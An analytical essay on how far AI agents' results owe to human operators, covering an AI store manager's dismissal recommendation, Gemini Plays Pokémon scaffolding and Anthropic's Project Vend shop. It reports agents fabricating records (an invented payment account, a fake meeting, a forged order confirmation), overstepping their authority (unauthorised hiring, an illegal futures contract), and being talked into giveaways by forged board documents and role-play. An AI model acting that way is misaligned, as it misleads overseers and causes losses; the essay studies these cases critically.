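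The headline of Stan (2026), *The AI store manager fired its first human*, is partly true. Luna, the AI manager, recommended that a person lose their job, based on its own rules and that person's conduct, and the person lost the job. "Fired" overstates Luna's part, because people made the final decision and acted on it. Luna also did not notice the problem and decide to act on it, as most readers would assume from the headline. Stan states plainly that Luna did not decide this on its own.

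Luna deserves credit for the rule and for its assessment once staff had raised the case, but not for the initiative. A defender of the headline could reasonably compare the last steps to a dismissal by a human manager, who may also get reminders from a personnel department and leave the dismissal itself to them. People would still say that the manager fired the worker. The reminder also did not impose anyone else's standard, because the rule was Luna's own. But a manager who deserves the credit for a dismissal usually starts the process, and Luna had excused the lateness for weeks or months. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said that a human boss would have acted much sooner.

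Andon Labs also replayed the scenario with seven models, three times each. TechFeed reports that four models recommended dismissal every time, while GPT-5.6 Terra never did. The recommendation therefore depends on the model, but reports disagree about which model Luna used. The Star names Claude Opus 4.8, while Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6. The replays compare models in the same scenario, so they cannot show how much the reminders mattered. To measure that, Andon Labs would have to replay the weeks before the first message with and without the reminders.

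The best evidence of how Luna acts unprompted is its earlier behaviour. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs reported in an earlier post that Luna and Mona, the agent running its Stockholm café, had let 27 unexcused late arrivals pass without a warning. But Pandey describes logs in which Luna gave this worker repeated warnings and extra training. Perhaps Andon Labs counted only formal warnings, or the two accounts cover different periods. Either way, no dismissal followed until staff intervened.

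Luna's attempt to hire a replacement received much less attention. Luna recommended an applicant who had missed the first interview appointment. After Andon Labs reminded it of the trouble with the previous worker, Luna decided to check references but could not reach any of the referees. It gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring them. Andon Labs then made at least one reference a condition of the job, which ended the application. The operators decided this outcome more directly than the dismissal. The dismissal alone gives the impression of a decisive manager, but the hiring episode suggests a lenient one whom the operators had to restrain.

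Andon Labs disclosed its part, admitting in its post that "we had to remind her to act" and publishing screenshots and conversation logs. Retellings tended to drop this qualification. Barmann put the firing in the headline and wrote in the article that the humans seemed to have led Luna to it. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says in its summary that the AI fired the worker and mentions human involvement only in the explanation below. In December, the summary of KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) said that Luna "made the decision" and left out the reminders. People are less likely to retell a prompted decision as a spontaneous one if the prompt is in the same sentence, as in "Luna recommended dismissal after staff told it to reread its own rules."

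Asking the agent is not a good substitute for checking the logs. In April a commenter asked for records showing which of the shop's decisions were human and which were Luna's. The reply in *On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's name, gave a few examples and said that most decisions happened without human input. That may be true of routine orders, but Luna can forget its own staff handbook, so it could also forget who prompted it to do something.

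### When operators are right to step in

According to Pandey, Petersson told Business Insider that Andon Labs would intervene if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, but had not needed to because the firing was warranted. He was using "intervene" to mean overruling the agent, which excludes the two messages to Luna, even though Luna would not have made its recommendation without them.

Operators often have good reasons to intervene. One is safety, including compliance with the law. Luna once approved a seven-day run of shifts that may have broken California's labour rules, and Andon Labs, as the legal employer, would have been liable. Another is money. When agents spend four days looking for a file that does not exist, the operators pay for every hour and learn little after the first day. Operators should also protect people who never agreed to bear the experiment's risks. A worker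 should not lose a job because of a model's mistake, and customers should not keep finding the shop closed. The guest who flew to San Francisco could fairly have complained if there had been no event. Stan reports Andon Labs' principle that nobody's livelihood should depend on an AI's judgement alone, and this is a sound reason for the human review.

These reasons show that the operators behaved well, but if an outcome depended on a rescue, leaving even a justified one out of the count makes the agent look more capable than it was.

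The distortion can be large. Suppose an agent would succeed unaided in a fraction p of its runs, and operators manage to rescue a fraction r of the runs that would otherwise fail. The share of runs that end in success is then

p + (1 − p)r.

If the agent succeeds alone in 20% of runs and operators rescue three-quarters of the rest, 80% of runs succeed. Someone who sees only the outcomes would overestimate the agent's own success rate by a factor of four. More skilful operators increase the overestimate because they rescue more of the failing runs.

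Early interventions can also make an agent look worse than it is. If operators step in at the first sign of trouble, they never find out whether the agent would have recovered. They can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what they will act on and how long they will wait, and by acting immediately only when something is dangerous or illegal. The Village's operators could have announced in May that they would name a type of venue if the agents had none after three weeks. When the deadline passed, it would have been clear that the agents, unaided, had finished a story but had not found anywhere to read it.

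## Accounting for changed tools, changed prompts and restarts

An operator's message usually helps an agent once, but a change to the scaffold, such as an edit to a program or a standing instruction, can help it on every later action. Scaffold changes are also easier to overlook, because the operator can make them without sending the agent a message.

An operator who changes an agent's tools can contribute knowledge of the task. Suppose an agent in an adventure game keeps walking into a locked door. Its operator works out that the agent has forgotten a key it picked up an hour earlier, and adds a program that lists the agent's possessions before every move. The program contains no instructions about doors, but the operator noticed the failure, found the cause and chose a remedy, which is a large part of solving the problem. If the agent then opens the door, a log of messages would contain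 no record of the operator's help.

### Repairs, general aids and aids for one obstacle

A repair makes the scaffold work as its operators intended. If a program drops every tenth button press, fixing it takes almost no credit from the agent, because the lost presses had nothing to do with how well the agent played. A general aid, such as a notebook, extends what the agent can do throughout the task. An aid for one obstacle helps where the agent is stuck and hardly anywhere else. This kind of aid takes the most credit from the agent, because the operator has to understand the obstacle to build the aid.

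It helps to classify a change by whether it would be useful in a game the operator had never seen, and by what prompted it. A route planner would help in almost any game with a map, so it looks like a general aid. If the operator added it while the agent was lost in a maze, it was also a fix for that maze. A log should therefore include the reason for each change as well as its content.

### How Gemini Plays Pokémon worked

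On 28 March 2025, Joel Zhang, a software engineer not affiliated with Google, began streaming Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue. In this Game Boy game, the player explores towns and caves, trains creatures called Pokémon and must beat eight gym leaders and a final series of opponents. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the experiment, which was called Gemini Plays Pokémon. Zhang explained the scaffold on the stream's About page, archived in June as *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025).

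The game ran in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. At each turn, the scaffold took a screenshot, laid a grid over it and read facts from the game's memory, such as the player's position and the condition of the team. It sent all this to Gemini, which either chose the next buttons or called a helper. The scaffold then pressed the buttons and waited for the game to update. About every 100 actions, a summary replaced the detailed record to keep the prompt from growing too long.

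Gemini was poor at reading the Game Boy's screen, so Zhang had the scaffold translate the game's memory into text. This included a map that gave each tile's type (water or grass, for example) and number of visits, but only for tiles Gemini had explored. At one point Zhang removed the pictures, and *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model played roughly as well without them. Most of its performance therefore depended on text that Zhang had arranged to give it.

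Both helpers were separate copies of Gemini with narrower prompts. The pathfinder simulated a route-finding procedure in its reasoning and checked the route against the map. The boulder puzzle strategist received a description of how boulders move and worked out which pushes would open the way. Another copy, called Guidance Gemini, criticised the player's decisions every 25 turns and suggested what to do next. It relied on the model's existing knowledge of the game, which was often wrong. Zhang chose not to supply a published walkthrough.

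The scaffold also hindered Gemini. Its delays between button presses made two tiles on the Cycling Road, a slope that pushes the player south, impossible to leave in the usual way. Gemini tried to escape for four hours before turning to Fly, a move that carries the player to a town. If Zhang had shortened the delays, the change would have been a repair, because it would have given Gemini nothing that a person holding a Game Boy lacks.

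### Was it cheating?

During the first run, Zhang changed the scaffold as difficulties arose, and some viewers called this cheating. Zhang replied in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* that the changes improved Gemini's general reasoning and decision-making and were "never specific hints". Zhang admitted giving one specific hint, telling Gemini to talk to an enemy twice to get a key, because a bug in the original game makes the second conversation necessary. Zhang added that Claude Plays Pokémon, a similar stream run by an Anthropic employee, had been refined in a comparable way before it went public.

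The boulder helper, an aid for one type of obstacle, does not fit this description. Zhang added it in Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game, after Gemini had solved two of the four boulder puzzles there and was making slow progress on the others. Those two solutions show that Gemini could sometimes solve the puzzles without it, so the helper may have saved time without being essential. Replaying the cave from a saved state, with and without the helper, would show how much time it saved.

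At least one instruction was also more specific than Zhang admitted in that answer. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, an essay written during the first run, describes how Gemini got lost in a maze on floor B3F of the Rocket Hideout. Zhang told it to stay on that floor and solve the maze. Gemini refused and left the floor, so the instruction did not help, but it still belongs in a log. The pathfinder, which Zhang added on 14 April, enabled Gemini to solve that maze, according to the stream's own notice.

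Gemini deserves credit for the reasoning inside both helpers, and *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model wrote most of their prompts. Zhang decided that Gemini needed helpers and what each should do. The choice of model also mattered a good deal. In the same scaffold, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find paths that were simpler than ones 2.5 Pro found.

The comparison with Claude is partly fair, since anyone who tests a scaffold before a public run can fix the failures they see. But they have to guess what will go wrong in parts of the game the agent has not reached, whereas Zhang could respond to each obstacle as it arose.

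The first run does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the game unaided. Still, "cheating" is too harsh a word for changes made live on a hobby project whose developer asked viewers not to treat it as a benchmark.

### The second run

Gemini completed the first run on 2 May after 813 hours. The second took 406.5 hours, and both Google and Zhang described it as fully autonomous. Zhang promised not to intervene unless a limitation of the system left Gemini permanently stuck, which might take weeks to establish. In that case Zhang would fix the problem and start the run again. This is a good rule because it prevents one run from mixing two scaffolds.

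It is less clear which scaffold the second run used. Zhang started it on 17 May, abandoned that attempt, and began again on 22 May so that viewers could watch it alongside a new Claude run. In *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, Zhang wrote that there were "no changes to prompts or tooling", but also that the new attempt was identical to the abandoned one "with minor harness improvements". Perhaps Zhang made the improvements before the run and meant that nothing would change during it. A numbered list of scaffold versions would have removed the doubt.

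The prompts had changed since the first run, in which Gemini wasted many hours looking for tea to give a thirsty guard, although the tea exists only in later remakes of the game. For the second run, the prompt told Gemini to act as a newcomer and disregard what it already knew about events and item locations. This was another fix the operators made after watching the agent fail. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the instruction seems to have prevented several such mistakes but may have hurt Gemini where its knowledge was correct.

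The newer run also used a later version of the model. It took a harder route, through an optional dungeon that the first run had skipped, yet Gemini got what it needed from an area called the Safari Zone in 5 attempts, compared with 17 in the first run. The finished scaffold probably helped, but the two totals don't show how much.

If nobody touched the scaffold for those 406.5 hours, "fully autonomous" accurately describes them, but not how the agent became able to finish the game. The whole first run was part of the set-up for the second, because it produced remedies for obstacles in the same game on which the second run tested the agent. The agent was like a student retaking an exam with notes that a tutor wrote after watching the first attempt.

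A better test would use a game that the operator has not yet watched the agent play. Zhang moved in this direction later in 2025. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that from Pokémon Yellow Legacy onward, the agent received tools for building its own specialists instead of hand-written ones. The agent beat that game's final opponents in August and completed Pokémon Crystal in November. People still repaired recurring failures between runs.

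### Comparing Gemini with Claude

David Hershey of Anthropic ran Claude Plays Pokémon on Pokémon Red, which is nearly identical to Blue. By late April 2025, Gemini had got almost twice as far in about 68,000 actions as Claude had in about 215,000. When someone on Reddit asked why Gemini had been so much more successful, Zhang answered, "Better framework, in my opinion."

Both models received annotated screenshots, data from the game's memory, a way to save text, and criticism from a second copy of themselves. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Gemini's screenshot labels were more detailed, and only Gemini had the text map. Claude had a tool that would walk it to any valid point on the screen, whereas Gemini had to plot its own path or call the pathfinder, which could plan across the explored map, far beyond the screen. Hershey also deliberately avoided building the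 best possible scaffold. A developer who adapted Hershey's basic scaffold to run Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's o3 stressed in *Research Notes* how much the results depend on the scaffold.

Separating a model's contribution from its scaffold's requires holding one of them fixed. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) describe each system by five features: the information it gets about the game, its tools, its memory, the feedback on its actions and any extra training. They had five models play Pokémon Emerald in the same scaffold as far as the first gym leader, with 15 standard milestones. Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, at about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached every milestone but took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. An average human player took 1 hour 22 minutes.

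Karten, Grigsby and colleagues also varied the scaffold. Models that succeeded in the purpose-built scaffold lost track of the game in general coding scaffolds such as Claude Code. Models with no scaffold made almost no progress.

An agent's ranking can also depend on whether it is measured by actions or by time. In PokéAgent the game keeps running while the model is reasoning, so slow reasoning adds time, whereas Zhang's and Hershey's scaffolds paused the game between actions. In the competition that accompanied the benchmark, the team that used the fewest actions, 649, came fifth by time.

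*SpeedrunBench* (2026) measured newer models on Pokémon Blue by how many game frames they needed to win the first badge. Claude Opus 5 needed 160,021, GPT-5.6 Sol 283,474 and Grok 4.6 477,140, while the human record is about 40,435. The three models would have tied if the benchmark had counted only completion.

Even a careful comparison can mix up scaffold versions. The PokéAgent paper describes Gemini Plays Pokémon as of mid-2025 and lists a notepad and self-generated tools. But in June 2025 Zhang was only considering adding notes, and Google described tool creation as a plan. The list probably fits the Yellow Legacy scaffold, but the paper's figure of 406 hours belongs to the earlier scaffold that finished Blue.

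### When the agent edits its own scaffold

*Continual Harness*, of which Zhang is a joint first author, has the model improve the scaffold. The agent starts with a picture of the screen, a text map of the visible area, the game's buttons and a generic prompt. At regular intervals, the same model takes on a second role, the Refiner, and checks the recent record for signs of failure, such as walking in circles or calling a tool wrongly. It then revises the system prompt, helper agents, reusable routines and memory. The game does not restart, and the agent's next action uses the edited scaffold.

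The experiments used three Gemini 3 models on Pokémon Red and Emerald, with at least three runs in each condition. They counted every button press needed to reach each milestone. For comparison, the researchers also ran a minimal scaffold that never changed and an expert scaffold built by people, with a route-finding program, a damage calculator and a list of objectives. If M, S and E are the presses needed with the minimal, self-edited and expert scaffolds, the share of the gap that self-editing closes is

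(M − S) / (M − E).

If the three scaffolds need 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 presses, self-editing closes two-thirds of the gap. Karten, Zhang and colleagues give the real share only as "a majority" on both games. The remaining gap was mostly in gyms with much dialogue and in battle strategy. *Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), a Princeton thesis on the PokéAgent benchmark, reports a stronger result with Gemini 3.1 Pro, where self-built scaffolds matched or beat the expert one up to about 80% completion.

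The benefit depended heavily on the model. These are the shares of Emerald's 31 milestones that each model reached, with the cost of running it:

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Self-edited scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42, when it began with a scaffold from an earlier run |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3% to 13% for a similar or higher cost |

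Flash-Lite did worse when it could edit its scaffold, so a ranking of models in one scaffold may not hold in another, even if the test treats every model identically. Pro reached 98% with a minimal scaffold, but that scaffold still included a text map. PokéAgent's bare models got almost nowhere, though Pro was also a newer model and played for 24 hours.

An agent can also introduce faults when it edits its own scaffold. During the Yellow Legacy run, the agent deleted a working menu tool and wrote a replacement, which never ran because the agent called it in the wrong format 842 times. The agent spent 1,003 turns, about three and a half hours, in a menu looking for a destination that was not on it. Time lost to faults the agent introduced counts against it, just as a useful tool it builds counts in its favour.

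### Credit for the earlier human edits

Karten, Zhang and colleagues state that in Gemini Plays Pokémon, people watching the stream did the Refiner's work on the system prompt and the built-in tools. The gap between the minimal and expert scaffolds roughly indicates how much such work can help, and it was large enough that automating the work saved a substantial number of button presses. This is good evidence that Zhang's edits in 2025 contributed to the result and were more than maintenance.

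A model can now make most of the edits itself, but that is not a good reason to give Zhang little credit for them. The models that did so came later than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Flash-Lite's results show that a weaker model can fail at the job. The experiment therefore does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have replaced Zhang in April 2025. That model did write most of the helper prompts, so it could do part of the work once a person had identified the problem.

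In *Continual Harness*, researchers wrote the text map, the editing tools and the Refiner's instructions, and they designed the Refiner to catch failures they had seen in Zhang's earlier runs. Knowledge of these failures is more general than a boulder helper, since an agent can walk in circles in any game. The agent deserves credit for noticing a particular failure and writing the remedy, and the researchers for telling it what kinds of failure to look for.

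### Restarts

An operator can also improve the published result by restarting the agent. By the pass@k formula, an agent that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a more than 95% chance in 14. An operator who restarts it until it succeeds will need five attempts on average. If the operator publishes only the successful run, the agent appears to have a perfect record.

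Attempts stop being independent when something carries over between them. If lessons from each failure raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points, from 20% on the first attempt to 60% on the fifth, the chance of at least one success in five is 93%. The agent learned and deserves credit for the improvement if its own notes made the difference, but much of the credit belongs to the operator if the improvement came from the operator's new tools.

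For this reason, "we reset the run" is incomplete information. Zhang wiped Gemini's memory on 22 May but kept the scaffold. In some *Continual Harness* runs, the game restarted but the agent kept the routines, helpers and memory from an earlier success. On Emerald, 99.6% of the routine calls in those runs, when editing continued, went to routines the agent had inherited. The cost of such a run should include the earlier one. (It is uncertain how much inheritance helps on Red. The main text of the paper reports faster progress at every milestone with continued editing, but an appendix reports that these runs fell behind even the minimal scaffold.)

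Zhang's rule of resetting after every fix keeps each completed run free of mid-run fixes, but it can hide the operator's help if only the last run is reported. Suppose four runs get stuck at four different obstacles, and the operator adds a remedy after each. The fifth run then finishes with no interventions, even though the operator dealt with all four obstacles. Nothing suggests that this happened in Zhang's second run, whose one known reset was unrelated to Gemini's progress. But an outsider could tell the two situations apart only from a count of discarded runs and scaffold versions.

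"Attempt" also needs a definition, because a player can fail many times within one run. In Yellow Legacy, the agent beat the final champion on its fourth try, after many losses to the four preceding opponents. Karten, Zhang and colleagues list 18 attempts against the first of these opponents and 20 against the second, but a player normally has to beat the first to reach the second, so they may have counted the two differently. Retries inside a game are part of normal play, and a report should keep them separate from operator restarts.

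The table applies the necessary counts to Zhang's work on Pokémon Blue. Google's main comparison covers two runs, both started with the Pokémon Squirtle. Its appendix mentions others that started with Charmander, including one with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with 2.5 Flash. The Charmander run with 2.5 Pro may be the one Zhang abandoned on 22 May, so there were at least four runs in total.

| Count | What to state | Gemini Plays Pokémon on Blue |
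|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Every start from the beginning, with its date and model | At least four, three of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Discarded runs | How far each one got, and why the operator ended it | At least one, which Zhang ended after five days to start level with Claude |
| Scaffold versions | A number and date for each, with every change, its kind and the failure that prompted it | Many, without numbers. They include the pathfinder, the boulder helper, the newcomer prompt and the "minor harness improvements" |
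| Memory carried over | Which notes, tools and prompts survived each restart, and who wrote them | On 22 May, none of Gemini's memory but nearly all of the scaffold |

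## Explaining an improvement when several things changed at once

When several things change at once, as the model and scaffold did between Gemini's two runs of Pokémon Blue, a better result does not show which change helped. This problem, which statisticians call confounding, affects almost any claim that an agent has improved, because operators rarely change only one thing after an agent fails. Project Vend, the shop that a Claude model ran in Anthropic's office, is a useful case because Anthropic published both the failure and the recovery, along with most of what it changed.

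### Phase one: a shop that lost money

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic named Claudius, ran the shop for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Under its instructions, Claudius owned a vending machine, had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. People at Andon Labs would restock the machine for an hourly fee and answer questions for free.

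Claudius chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not send real emails. Claudius deserves credit for finding suppliers on the web, such as two sellers of Dutch goods when someone asked for a brand of chocolate milk, but it never had to get a real wholesaler to deliver. Andon Labs could influence the price of stock and labour, so the size of the loss depended partly on what it charged. The published instructions contain a placeholder instead of the hourly fee.

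The shop's value fell most steeply after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others made similar requests. Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without checking its costs. It also missed a profitable sale. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a soft drink that sells online for $15 per six cans, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

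Customers persuaded Claudius to give them discount codes and free goods. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. At that discount, an item bought for $8 and priced at $10 sells at a 50-cent loss. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius announced it would abolish discount codes, then brought them back within days.

The customers made these losses more likely, but Claudius could have said no. Anthropic blamed many of the mistakes on missing tools and weak prompts, and suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree. Better tools would address the first problem and a different model might address the second, so either change could plausibly have improved the shop.

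The starting scaffold was also rough. In Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview with Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson recalls building the first version in about three days, mostly from the code of a simulated shop. Even a large improvement over such a hasty first attempt may not be impressive. Petersson remembers the model as Sonnet 3.5, while Anthropic names 3.7, which is a good reason to record the version at the time.

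### Everything that changed by phase two

Anthropic's *Project Vend* post on phase two, published in December 2025, reported that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes the weekly chart as showing heavy losses in April and May, then steady profits from October.

The table lists each change and who contributed it. Customers count as audience even though Anthropic employs them, because most of them did not run the experiment.

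| Change | Contributor | How it could have raised profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later 4.5, in place of 3.7 | Agent, although the operators chose the model | Better judgement about prices and customers |
| Software for tracking customers, suppliers and orders | Operator | Fewer forgotten orders |
| Stock records that always show what each item cost | Operator | Fewer sales below cost |
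| A web browser and deeper search | Operator | Cheaper suppliers and better delivery estimates |
| Payment links, reminders and feedback forms | Operator | Payment before Claudius orders the goods |
| Mandatory checks of price and delivery time | Operator for the rule, agent for the research | Higher and more realistic prices |
| New prompts | Operator | Fewer unwise discounts |
| Parallel branches of Claudius for different chat threads | Operator | Less confusion between requests |
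| A "CEO" agent, Seymour Cash | Operator for the role, agent for its decisions | Sales targets and refusals |
| A merchandise agent, Clothius | Operator for the role, agent for its designs and sales | New products with good margins |
| A second machine in San Francisco and shops in New York and London | Operator | More customers |
| A laser engraver that Andon Labs bought | Operator | Cheaper engraving of metal cubes |
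| Customers who tired of asking for deals | Audience | Less pressure to give money away |

The parallel branches appear in the founders' interview but not in Anthropic's post, so even a long published list of changes can be incomplete. Anthropic also thanks two people for "some sales advice" but doesn't say whether the advice reached the agents.

These changes also did not all happen at once. Anthropic states that there was no clean boundary between the phases and that it kept changing the design throughout. "Phase two" therefore covers a series of different set-ups, and the average profit over that period cannot be attributed to any one of them.

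Anthropic's profit chart combines all locations, so extra shops can raise the total without any improvement in the agent. If one shop makes $50 a week, four like it make $200. But extra shops are a poor explanation for the change from loss to profit unless the new ones had better customers or products.

Anthropic counts the mandatory checks among its most effective changes. This is plausible, since Claudius's costliest habit in phase one was quoting a price before looking up the cost. The Decoder goes further with the subheading "Structure drives profitability more than raw intelligence". No published comparison supports that ranking. Sonnet 4.5 may also have been better than Sonnet 3.7 at following the procedure, in which case the rule and the model both contributed to the same sale.

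An agent that can see its costs may still sell at a loss. The Decoder reports margins above 40% on the branded stress balls but a 50% loss on each branded hat. The metal cubes became easier to sell at a profit once Andon Labs could engrave them itself. If Andon Labs did not charge the shop for the engraver, the cubes' margin leaves out a cost that an independent shop would have to pay.

### Did the CEO agent help?

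Anthropic introduced Seymour Cash to put pressure on Claudius. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently. After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved.

Cash approved lenient requests about eight times as often as it refused them, with more than 800 approvals and more than 100 refusals, so it was less strict than those two figures make it look. Refunds also tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up the whole price of an item, while a discount gives up only part of it.

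Whether the shop gave away less money overall depends on the starting amounts. Let D, G, R and C be what it lost to discounts, giveaways, refunds and store credits in a typical month before Cash arrived. If the average size of each stays the same, the monthly loss changes by

2R + C − 0.8D − 0.5G.

Suppose the shop had been losing $200 to discounts, $100 to giveaways, $100 to refunds and $50 to store credits. Its total losses would then have risen by $40, despite the large fall in discounts. If refunds had started at $50 instead, total losses would have fallen by $60. Anthropic gives the proportional changes but not the dollar amounts, so we can't tell from its figures whether Cash saved money.

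A shop that triples its sales may triple its refunds without becoming more generous, so a fair comparison would count refunds per hundred sales. Cash may not have caused the fall in discounts, which Anthropic also attributes to better prompts and to customers growing tired of haggling.

Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite its CEO, Cash. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund said in the Latent Space interview that Claudius would appeal to Cash about a customer's difficult situation, Cash would allow an exception, and the two would gradually come to agree. Some nights they exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

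This doubt is reasonable but untested. The refusals may have prevented some expensive favours, and only a period without Cash, with everything else unchanged, could show the net effect. The steady profits began in October, but Cash was probably at work before then, because one of its messages sets a target for the third quarter. Anthropic's release of Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September fits the timing better, though matching dates are weak evidence when so much else was changing.

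### People who stopped expensive mistakes

Claudius still had no access to a payment interface in phase two, so a person had to make each purchase. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, an earlier interview, Backlund described the operators as lenient about large purchases but unwilling to buy something like a $6,000 titanium cube. They also stopped an email in which one of their vending agents offered someone at MIT a budget of $1 million for "state of the art NLP algorithms" to put in its machine. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.)

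Employees outside the project prevented other mistakes. A product engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Claudius also began negotiating to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. A colleague had to point out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was below California's minimum.

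The choice of a CEO also had to be corrected. Anthropic had asked Claudius to hold a vote on the new agent's name. One participant claimed to speak for all of Apple's employees, and Claudius credited his suggestion with 164,000 votes. Claudius later confused naming the CEO with choosing one and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job. Anthropic reports that the project's overseers had to take control back from him, while Petersson recalls that the human CEO resigned the next day. An intervention log would show whether the operators or a member of the audience ended his time as CEO.

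Vetoes can matter a great deal even if people seldom use them. Suppose a shop earns $100 a week for 50 weeks, and in one of those weeks a person blocks a worthless $6,000 purchase. The shop makes a $5,000 profit, but without the veto it would have lost $1,000. A person had to make the purchases in both phases, so this requirement does not explain why phase two went better than phase one. But it does mean that the profit does not prove the agents could run the shop alone. Anthropic concedes that they still needed "a great deal of human support".

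### Why the agents' own accounts are not evidence

When Cash announced the third-quarter target of $15,000, it gave the revenue so far as $2,649.20 and the remaining gap as $12,287.25. The correct gap is $12,350.80, which is $63.55 more. The stated gap would fit revenue of $2,712.75, so Cash may have mixed figures from different times. The error is small, but readers of the message would not know which number to trust. After one of their all-night conversations, Cash also announced an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents", although Anthropic's shops were on two.

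Other false reports were more serious. In phase one, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. After spending a night and a morning claiming to be a person, it recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. The Cognitive Revolution interview describes a worse case, in which Andon Labs asked for proof of an order that an agent had not placed, and the agent sent itself a fake confirmation and forwarded it.

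An outsider should check an agent's reported profit against payment records, supplier receipts and a count of the stock. Backlund said Andon Labs kept the shop's balance in its own database, where card payments appeared. A ledger like that is much better evidence than the agent's messages, if it also includes the costs that other people paid.

### The Wall Street Journal trial

Anthropic's employees had largely stopped trying to trick Claudius by late 2025, so Anthropic let outsiders try. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal described her newsroom's three-week trial in an article that To Vima republished. The trial began in mid-November with Sonnet 3.7. After a week, Anthropic switched to the later set-up, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Stern received the stock, loaded the machine and recorded what was in it.

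The first version of Claudius kept to its rules while only a few people could message it, but followed them less reliably after nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One journalist persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day of free goods. Another invented a company rule against charging, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

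According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, Claudius started with $1,000 and could make purchases of up to $80 by itself. A PlayStation 5 costs several times that, so a person probably approved the purchase and shares the blame. The newsroom later returned the console, which may explain why the headline gives a smaller loss than Stern does.

The second version did better for a while. Cash ended the free promotion, and Claudius turned down requests for lower prices. Then the reporter behind the Soviet story presented forged board documents that suspended Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. Cash eventually accepted them, and everything became free again.

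Because the same newsroom dealt with both versions, differences between workplaces cannot explain the results. But the model and the tools again changed together, and each version had only one run. The later version was also at a disadvantage because the journalists had already practised for a week. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, told Stern that earlier models would have done far worse. Sonnet 3.7 had much the same outcome as Sonnet 4.5, although a measure such as dollars lost per day might have shown a difference.

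The trial provides better evidence about the audience. The set-up was making money in Anthropic's office, where customers had tired of the game, but it gave its stock away in the newsroom, where people were new to it. The comparison is not exact, because the newsroom shop was also newer and smaller, and reporters are unusually persistent. Still, it suggests that the office profits depended partly on customers who were willing to pay.

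### The comparisons that would separate the causes

Separating the effect of a new model from the effect of new tools requires results for the old and new models, each with the old and new tools. Here "tools" means everything the operators changed except the model. The weekly profits in the table are invented.

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | −$100, as in phase one | $20, a missing comparison |
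| **New model** | −$40, a missing comparison | $150, as in phase two |

Someone who sees only phase one and phase two knows that profit rose by $250. With the missing results, it becomes clear that the new tools add $120 for the old model and $190 for the new one. The new model adds $60 with the old tools and $130 with the new ones. The model and the tools reinforce each other, perhaps because a stronger model makes better use of cost records. If the four profits are P with subscripts for the model and then the tools, the extra gain from combining them is

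P(new, new) − P(old, new) − P(new, old) + P(old, old) = 150 − 20 + 40 − 100 = $70.

The operators should run the four versions at the same time in similar offices and randomly assign a version to each office. Otherwise, customers who lose interest after a few months will make the later versions look better. Each version also needs several runs, because one large order of metal cubes could outweigh a month of snack sales. To test the effect of Cash, the CEO, the operators would add a version with the new model and all the new tools but without Cash. Testing every combination of the 13 changes listed earlier would take 2^13, or 8,192, versions, so it makes sense to group most of the changes.

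Simulation makes it easier to change only the model. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives each model the same tools, instructions and $500, and records its bank balance after a simulated year. Averaged over five runs, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,018, Opus 4.7 with $10,937 and Opus 5 with $11,182. The $245 difference between the last two is far smaller than the uncertainty in either average, which is more than $1,000. The larger differences on the leaderboard are good evidence that a better model can earn more with unchanged tools, but not that a better model explains the improvement in Anthropic's office. Simulated customers can demand refunds, but they don't try to deceive the agent with forged board minutes.

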